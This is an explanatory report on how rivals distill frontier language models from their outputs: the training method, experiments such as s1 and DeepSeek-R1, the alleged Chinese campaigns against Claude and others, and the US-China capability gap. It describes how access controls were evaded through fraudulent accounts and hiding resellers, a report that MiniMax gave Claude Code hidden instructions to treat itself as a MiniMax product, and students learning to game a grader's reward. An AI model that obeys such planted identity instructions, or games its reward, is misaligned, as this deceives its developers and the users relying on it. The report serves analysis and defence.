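# Can access controls stop rivals from copying frontier AI through its outputs?

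## What is distillation, and why can a model's answers pass on its abilities?

Distillation is the training of one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. The name goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. AI companies now routinely distill their own models by running a large, expensive model on many questions and training a smaller, cheaper one on the answers.

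The same technique works on somebody else's model. The companies with the strongest language models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to them through chat websites and through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. They charge by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word. Language models learn from text, so a competitor can collect a provider's outputs and train a rival model on them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers did this. Providers forbid it in their terms of service and try to prevent it with access controls, which are rules and technical limits on who may use a model, how much they may use it, and what they are shown. How much these controls can achieve against a well-funded competitor depends first on which abilities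 a rival model can learn from the outputs.

### Where another model's outputs can enter training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Developers set the parameters in three broad stages.

In pretraining, the training software runs through trillions of tokens of text and adjusts the model's parameters to make each actual next token more probable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language, facts and computer code, but it continues texts and does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning applies the same next-token training to a much smaller set of chosen examples, each a question with a good response. Reinforcement learning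 then uses the model's own attempts instead of these examples. A grader scores the attempts, and the software makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

Another model's outputs can enter at any of these stages, and they enter pretraining data even when no one intends it. DeepSeek's researchers found that some web pages they had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their base model may have indirectly gained knowledge from those answers, but deny adding such material on purpose. Distillers, who collect a provider's outputs to train a competing model, concentrate on the later two stages, where a modest amount of well-chosen material has a large effect.

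### Answers as examples to imitate

In the simplest case the distiller assembles a list of questions, sends each one to the teacher, stores the responses and fine-tunes the student on the resulting pairs. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give a formula for the quantity that this training makes as small as possible, the loss. In slightly simpler notation it reads:

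$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{(q,\,r)\,\in\,D} \; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P_S\left(r_k \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}\right)$$

Here *S* is the student and *D* is the set of pairs the distiller has collected, each a question *q* and the teacher's response *r*. The first sum runs over all the pairs and the second over the *m* tokens of each response. The *k*-th token of the response is *r<sub>k</sub>*, and the tokens before it are *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>*k*−1</sub>. *P<sub>S</sub>* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the response so far. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign turns the sum into a penalty.

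If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that token is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The software calculates which way to shift each parameter to reduce the total penalty, makes a small shift, and repeats. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, derive how strongly each token affects these shifts and find that the effect shrinks toward zero for tokens the student already predicts with confidence, so nearly all the learning comes from tokens on which the student and teacher disagree.

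The loss formula does not measure ability, and a student could in principle lower its loss by memorising the responses. But when there are thousands of varied questions, a parameter change that helps reproduce one response tends to last only if it also helps with others, and what helps across many problems is mostly method. Distilled students also do better on questions outside their training set, which is evidence that they learn something general. Careful experimenters remove from the training set anything that overlaps with the test.

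In a richer form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to all possible tokens at each position, not just the token it chose. In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) train with an equal blend of both methods. The richer form requires the teacher's internal scores, which the model's owner has but a customer who receives only text does not, so commercial distillers mostly have to use the formula above.

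### Reasoning traces as worked solutions

Since late 2024, the strongest models have written out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace, is better training material than the final answer because of how language models compute.

A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. Asked for 17 × 24 with no room to work, it has to produce 408 in one go. A reasoning trace breaks the problem into steps that each fit within that limit: 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. The model can use each line it has written to work out the next. A student model that is trained only on the answer "408" has to learn to do all the steps at once, and on a hard problem it may only be able to memorize the answer. If it is trained on the trace, it learns small steps, most of which recur in other problems.

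Traces also contain the false starts and checking that finished answers usually omit. People who write example solutions tend to leave these out, as DeepSeek's researchers point out, so a student model trained on such solutions has no examples of recovering from an error. Ding and colleagues found that many of the tokens a student predicts worst, and which therefore influence its training most, are self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words carry hardly any mathematical content, but they mark the points where a model stops and reconsiders.

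Two sets of experiments have measured the difference. Chen and colleagues took examples containing a question, a reasoning trace and an answer, and varied which parts counted towards the loss. Students scored worst on competition mathematics when only the answer counted, and much better whenever the trace counted, whether or not the other parts did. In about nine out of ten sampled examples, the trace already contained everything of substance in the answer section. Training on only the first half of each sequence kept about 91 percent of the performance achieved with full sequences, while training on only the second half did much worse.

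In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) generated about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers and trained students on the full traces, shortened rewrites, or the final answers alone. A nine-billion-parameter student reached 86.2 percent accuracy with full traces from one of the teachers, 81.5 to 83.0 percent with rewrites that kept around a tenth of the text, and 78.1 percent with answers alone. With a more thorough method of fine-tuning, the answer-only student's accuracy fell to 55.0 percent because it lost the ability to stop writing.

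Both comparisons probably understate how useful bare answers would be to a paying customer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the answer-only student was given the trace but not trained to produce it, so it practised finishing solutions without learning how to start them. In Griot and colleagues' experiments, most answers were a single letter or number, whereas a commercial model that hides its trace still returns a written explanation, often including the main steps. All three students that Griot and colleagues trained on each kind of material did best with full traces, worse with shortened ones and worst with bare answers, but the size of the gap between full traces and bare answers depends a good deal on what a provider still shows.

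### Judgments as grades

A teacher can also help a student that never imitates a word of it. In DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, and a grader gives the *i*-th attempt a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. The software converts the reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the 16 rewards spread. Suppose four of the student's 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while twelve are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

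All of this depends on the grader. A simple program can check a number or run code against test cases, but it can't tell a good legal memo from a bad one. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek had its own model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and trained a separate grading model on them. A distiller can use a rival's stronger model to judge the answers instead. Anthropic reports that some of the requests it traced to DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric. It also reports that distillers collect tens of thousands of tasks from a teacher model to train their student models on.

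Grades are short, so they cost little, and they remain useful even when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. But a student trained for a long time on a model's grades learns to score well without getting better at the task. DeepSeek's researchers saw the reward rise while the student's results in programming contests fell, and they used this kind of grading only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

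### What the distiller has to bring

Distillation still requires a base model, which the teacher's outputs do not supply. DeepSeek fine-tuned six openly available models on the same set of roughly 800,000 examples, most of them traces from its reasoning model R1, and tested them on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The smallest, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9 percent of the problems, while Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters solved 55.5, 69.7 and 72.6 percent. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters solved 70.0 percent, slightly less than a Qwen model under half its size, so the quality of pretraining seems to matter as well as scale. The distillation data came to about 4.3 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a base model.

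A rival also needs computing power. Fine-tuning takes little, but pretraining a competitive base model takes a great deal, and so does reinforcement learning on top. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours on its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, and for about 80 more on R1. The rival also needs training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act and a program can check the result. A teacher's transcripts show what a good session of software engineering looks like, but they don't give the student anywhere to practise. DeepSeek ran into this difficulty when attempts at software tasks took so long to evaluate that its researchers did little large-scale reinforcement learning on them. R1 solved 49.2 percent of the problems in one software-engineering test, compared with 42.0 percent for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, a much smaller gain than it made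 in mathematics.

Engineering skill is harder to quantify. *DeepSeek-R1* lists several approaches that failed, including grading each reasoning step separately and using a search method borrowed from game-playing programs. Reinforcement learning also failed to help the smaller models the team first tried. A distiller without people who can recognise when an approach is failing will waste much of the data it collects.

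Imitation alone also tends to leave the student weaker than the teacher. DeepSeek's best student model scored 72.6 percent, compared with 79.8 for R1. DeepSeek's researchers expected that reinforcement learning after distillation would improve the students considerably, but left that step to others. They thought a developer may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning to move past the existing frontier. If so, distillation is better suited to catching up than to overtaking, although a laboratory that catches up cheaply has more money left for those other steps.

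### A thousand examples, or eight hundred thousand

How much material does a distiller need? Two results from early 2025 shaped the early answers, and they differ by a factor of 800.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning traces for 59,029 questions from a Google Gemini model, whose API displayed its traces at the time. They then selected 1,000 questions that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these questions and their traces took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. Budget forcing, which inserts the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise end its reasoning, raised the score to 17, one fewer than the Gemini model solved.

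DeepSeek's distillations used the 800,000 examples described above. As a control, its researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. It scored 47.0 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled version.

| 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released, tuned for chat | none | none | 26.7% |
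| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | 47.0% |
| s1 | Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| s1 with budget forcing | Gemini | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek's own distillation | DeepSeek-R1 | about 800,000 | 72.6% |

The table shows only a rough trend, because its rows differ in teacher and starting point as well as in quantity, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Within their own experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000, while training on 1,000 picked at random did far worse. Yet only 53.6 percent of the chosen traces reached the right answer. Since the student improved so much anyway, it seems to be learning to reason at length, check its work and try again with mathematics it already had, and is probably not learning mathematics from the traces.

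*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents s1 as its own research, describes the ability to reason as latent in the pretrained weights. This is the experimenters' own interpretation, but DeepSeek's results also support it. Reinforcement learning without a teacher's traces raised DeepSeek-V3-Base's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, which would have been unlikely if the model had lacked the basis for the ability. However, the base model's training data included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so some of the latent ability may have come from another developer's model. To test for this, DeepSeek repeated the training on a small Qwen model that predated the first public reasoning model. Its score rose to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for the chat-tuned version of the same model.

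In s1.1, the successor to s1, the developers replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's. They report better results, so a better teacher helped even with 1,000 examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists s1.1 as the family's main version. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 with full and shortened traces suggest that the completeness of the reasoning also matters, along with the number of examples.

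The student model in s1 was already good at mathematics and was tested on short problems with numerical answers, so the results don't prove that a thousand stolen answers can reproduce a frontier model. If a competitor's base model already has most of what a task requires, a small number of answers may be enough to bring out the ability, and a thousand requests are too few for any usage limit to catch. Abilities that the base model lacks, such as carrying out a software project over several days with unfamiliar tools, should take far more examples, along with practice in suitable environments. Nobody has published an experiment like s1 for that sort of work, so the amount of material a distiller would need can only be inferred.

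### What the outputs cost

Anthropic attributes 16 million exchanges to the three Chinese developers together. If each exchange produced 4,000 tokens of output, the total would be 64 billion tokens, which would cost $960,000 at $15 per million. The 4,000 figure is a guess; for comparison, DeepSeek's own training examples averaged 5,355 tokens.

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* gives that price for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older mid-range model, with half off for customers who can wait for their answers. Some current prices are higher and others are lower, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

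| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 64 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $640,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $15 | $960,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $1.28 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $2.56 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $3.2 million |

The distiller also pays for the questions it sends. At Fable 5.2's rate of $8 per million input tokens, questions of 1,000 tokens each would add $128,000. Long agent sessions, which resend the whole history to the model at each step, could add several million dollars at the full input price, though much less at the discounted rate for text the provider has kept in memory. A small purchase of a thousand traces of the length DeepSeek used would cost only about $80 at $15 per million tokens.

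Developers seldom disclose what a frontier model costs to train. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and its successors have almost certainly cost more. The $960,000 is less than one percent of that, and even the most expensive row in the table is only about three percent. The tokens look more expensive beside the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for training R1, which excludes the base model, staff and failed experiments. A million dollars' worth of a rival's tokens would have cost more than three times that amount. The tokens mainly save the expense of finding a method that works and making good examples, which no published table lists separately. In either comparison, the list price of the outputs is too low to deter a well-funded competitor.

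### Controls on access, and the routes around them

Since price will not keep a competitor away, providers have to rely on other barriers. They can restrict who gets an account. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and it has tightened verification for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which distillers had exploited. Providers can also limit how much each customer uses the model, and run software that searches traffic for the repetitive, narrowly aimed requests typical of distillation. Finally, they can restrict what customers see. Ding and colleagues note that makers of proprietary models commonly withhold the reasoning trace or replace it with a shortened version, called a reasoning summary. Researchers have also proposed altering the trace to make it less useful for training another model.

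These measures affect the three uses of a teacher model differently. An identity check, if it works, blocks all three: imitating the teacher's answers, training on its reasoning traces, and using it as a grader. A usage limit hinders a distiller who needs millions of exchanges but barely affects one who needs a thousand. Hiding the reasoning trace removes the best training material, unless the distiller can reconstruct it, but still leaves the written answers and the grades.

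Distillation is also only one form of capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from the developer that first had it to others. An intruder can steal a model's weights (its parameters) and run the model directly, without training a student. A competitor can hire the people who built the model or read what they have published. It can also start from open weights, which a developer has put online for anyone to download. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, together with a paper on how it had trained the model. Anyone who wanted traces from R1 could then generate them on their own machines, without an account and in any quantity.

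## What copying has been documented, and how much progress does it explain?

Between January 2025 and September 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused six Chinese developers by name of distilling American models. The accusations grew more detailed, but the accusers have withheld most of the evidence. The copying's contribution to China's progress is even harder to establish, and US officials and people close to the Chinese developers disagree about it.

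### What the companies reported

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. It told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish that evidence. DeepSeek's researchers deny copying on purpose. Examining R1 can't easily show whether they did, because a model that picked up OpenAI's phrasing from the web would look much like one trained on answers its developers had bought from OpenAI.

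In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported that others had distilled their models. Google described an operation of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

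Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to two US senators dated June 10, 2026. Reuters saw the letter, and AsiaOne carried the Reuters report as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

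| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive questions | synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, tool use, data analysis, vision | metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
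| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | metadata and infrastructure, with timings that matched its public product plans |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | not given in Reuters' account |

For the February cases, Anthropic published totals, a description of its methods, and one prompt resembling those it had seen. It claimed high confidence in the attributions and said that in some cases other companies had observed the same actors on their platforms. It did not publish logs, account details or the dates of the campaigns, so outsiders cannot check the counts. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, labels all four figures as provider allegations that nobody has independently verified.

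Even if the counts are right, it is uncertain how much training data the developers obtained. Distillers often buy access through transfer stations, which are resellers that relay requests and hide who sent them. Anthropic found one such network mixing distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. US agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work. Some of the exchanges may therefore never have reached a training set. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models.

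### The advisory of September 2026

The US government had already complained in general terms in April 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract American models' capabilities. The NSA, CISA and FBI published the fullest official account in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three agencies, which handle signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal policing, added StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies that Anthropic had named. They wrote that the six had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government likely knew.

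The agencies list the American models that each company allegedly used as teachers and the skills it sought to copy. Some details are specific, such as the claim that MiniMax gave Claude Code hidden instructions to make it treat itself as a MiniMax product. But in the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies do not explain how they know which American models contributed to which of the companies' models.

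The agencies' list of models distilled by DeepSeek does not fit well with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out after that, according to dates compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

| Teacher the agencies list for DeepSeek | Released | Available before R1? | Available by the end of June 2025? |
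|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 24, 2025 | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | no | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | no | yes |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | no | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | no | no |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | no | no |

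The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are ambiguous. The agencies may have meant "R1" and "V3" to include later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could therefore have helped with the May update to R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with V3.2. This reading makes most of the list possible, though "mid-2025" would still be wrong.

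It also means that the list has little bearing on the version of R1 released in January 2025. Of the teacher models named, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller related model were on sale in time to train it, and none of these was a reasoning model. DeepSeek may have copied from OpenAI's o1, which was a reasoning model, but the agencies do not list it.

The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is possible, but Moonshot had little time to do it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, according to the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Anthropic also switched the model off worldwide a few days after launch, when the US Commerce Department restricted it. Because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot must have done most of its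 pretraining before it could have obtained any of Fable 5's outputs. Those outputs could still have contributed to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At 4,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost about $9,000. The omission therefore matters only if DeepSeek copied far more than Anthropic detected, or if the agencies are counting what American companies spent to build the models that produced the data.

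### The Chinese reply and the Chinese documents

On September 9, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026) reported the September response in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, and objected that the agencies provided no evidence. That is a fair criticism of the attributions, but the ministry's general defence of distillation does not address the narrower charge that these companies used false accounts to get around a ban.

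The easiest evidence to check comes from Chinese researchers themselves. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and using the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described generating training material with GPT-4 and GPT-4o in languages other than Chinese, scoring it, and training smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper involving the food-delivery company Meituan, researchers used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming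 problems, and trained a smaller model to organise such teams.

These papers show that Chinese researchers trained models on American outputs and wrote about it openly. But they cover research projects and small models, and do not reveal what went into the flagship models of the companies the agencies accuse. Reuters also found that government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models. When US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, the regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

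A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay once for the answer to a difficult question, then train on it repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Much of the argument about distillation concerns the gap between Chinese and American models, so it helps to know how analysts measure it. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that a model's expected score depends on its ability and on two properties of the test:

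$$\text{Score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the ability of model *m*, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *a<sub>b</sub>* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Epoch fits all these values together to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible, so it can compare models that were not tested on exactly the same benchmarks.

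To turn points into time, an analyst needs to know how fast the leading models improve. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. SCSP gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 a score of 158, so

$$\frac{163 - 158}{14} \times 12 \approx 4.3 \text{ months.}$$

Moonshot agreed that it was behind. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* acknowledges that the model's overall performance trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

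Converting points to months gives only a rough estimate, since the frontier moves in jumps. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of nearly seven months. But when Epoch measured the lag directly, by checking when closed models had first reached the same scores, it averaged only four months.

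Looking up dates in this way gives a backward-looking gap. scaling01 placed K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. A forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. For the same rivalry in the same month, scaling01's trend lines imply that Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic launched in April 2026, about 11 months after its launch.

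The choice of tests makes a similar difference. Using a rival index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gives more weight to everyday programming and agent tasks, scaling01 put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

In its own tests, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). It rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 more favourably, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and in cybersecurity to a Claude model released four months earlier (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 did less well in cybersecurity, performing significantly below the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

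| Measured | Chinese model | Test | Distance behind the American frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | the best at each date | Epoch's index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | about 8 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, as estimated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
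| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | MiniMax-M4 | Artificial Analysis index | 18 points |

The last row comes from *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. In early December, the highest-ranked Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap had been 4 points in January. Part of the increase came from a change to the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, on which Chinese models do worse. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

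Epoch's index also shows a recent American jump. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. That is 16 points above K3's 158, or nearly 14 months at the usual rate. Measured by dates, K3 was eight or nine months behind Fable 5.2, and newer Chinese models had appeared by then, so the true gap was probably smaller. Scores published at different times also don't match exactly, partly because Epoch has changed its statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. For example, Epoch has published both 164 and 166 for Claude Fable 5.1.

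There are so many measures of the AI gap between the US and China that people can find a number to support almost any story. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a lag of up to nine months. Measurements in months have varied less than the headlines, and most put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind, about where they have been since 2023. The gap appears to have widened towards the end of 2026.

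### Why the gap cannot identify its cause

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The three agencies go further and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic is more cautious, saying the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

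A measured gap reflects everything both sides do. If it shrinks by 5 points in a year, the follower may have copied the leader's outputs, but it may also have found a better training method, bought better data, released its models sooner, or concentrated on the skills that the index tests. The leader may also have had a slow year or held back its best model. Any mixture of these could produce the same 5-point change. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, acknowledges that "convergence does not establish causation."

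Followers also have advantages that don't depend on copying outputs. As scaling01 points out, the leader's products show which directions are worth pursuing. A developer that knows a kind of training works can skip many of the experiments the leader needed to discover that.

Kimi K3's particular strengths are only weak evidence that Moonshot copied coding skills from Claude. Distillers mostly asked Claude for help with coding and tool use, and Kimi K3 is strongest in coding, while on Epoch's hardest mathematics tests it remained behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Copying would explain this pattern, but a company working entirely on its own would probably also have concentrated on coding, because it is the skill customers pay for and programs can check the results automatically.

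A proper test would train the same base model twice with the same computing budget, once with outputs from American models and once without. DeepSeek came close to this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which improved far more through distillation from R1 than through reinforcement learning alone. But that model was fairly small, and DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning traces. The accused companies could run the same comparison on their flagship models, though a company that had used forbidden data would have little reason to publish the result.

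### Timing and volume

Without such an experiment, the order of events offers some evidence. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's chart, the gap was roughly 26 points in September 2023 and roughly 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 it had grown back to about 9. The agencies date the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024". The gap therefore shrank mostly before the documented campaigns could have had much effect, and it grew during their first full year.

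The copying may still have helped. Chinese developers may have distilled American models before anyone was watching for it, and the gap might have grown faster in 2025 without the campaigns. But showing that distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed would require evidence from 2023 and 2024, and the published accusations barely cover those years.

The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation must be the core of the companies' work. If so, the companies that copied most might be expected to have the best models, but Anthropic's counts do not follow that pattern. DeepSeek accounts for about 0.3 percent of the exchanges. Moonshot had about a quarter as many as MiniMax in February, yet by July it had the model that scaling01 treats as the leading Chinese one. Z.ai does not appear in Anthropic's counts, although CAISI judged its GLM-5.2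 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

The comparison is weak evidence against the agencies because the counts cover only the traffic that one provider detected. The agencies say Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. A model can also learn about as much from a small set of well-chosen examples as from a far larger one, as in the s1 experiment. But this weakens the agencies' inference too, because large campaigns do not show that distillation is the core of anyone's development if volume is a poor guide to what a model learns.

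### The case of GLM-5.3

The most detailed argument against the distillation explanation concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. On many benchmarks it beat Kimi K3, a model about three times its size, and on some it beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In his newsletter article *GLM-5.3* (*Interconnects*, 2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert examined how Z.ai achieved these results and concluded that distillation was not the major factor.

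Lambert's main evidence is Z.ai's own description of GLM-5.3. The model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says it only scaled up post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining), using more training environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. Lambert argues that distilling another model can't give a company environments, the infrastructure to run them, or the methods for combining them. He also says American data companies increasingly sell such environments to Chinese developers, who can therefore buy some of the same training material that American laboratories use.

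Lambert gives even more weight to release schedules. He estimates that Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often spend months on testing. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in May and releases it the same month. The public sees a one-month gap, although the models were finished four months apart. The Chinese company can also use the American testing period to keep improving its scores. Some of the apparent catching up may therefore reflect release dates rather than a change in what either side can build.

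Lambert mentions other advantages too. Z.ai has worked on the GLM series since 2021 and recruits from Tsinghua University. It probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than its American rivals do, and its flagship model handles only text, which leaves fewer skills to train.

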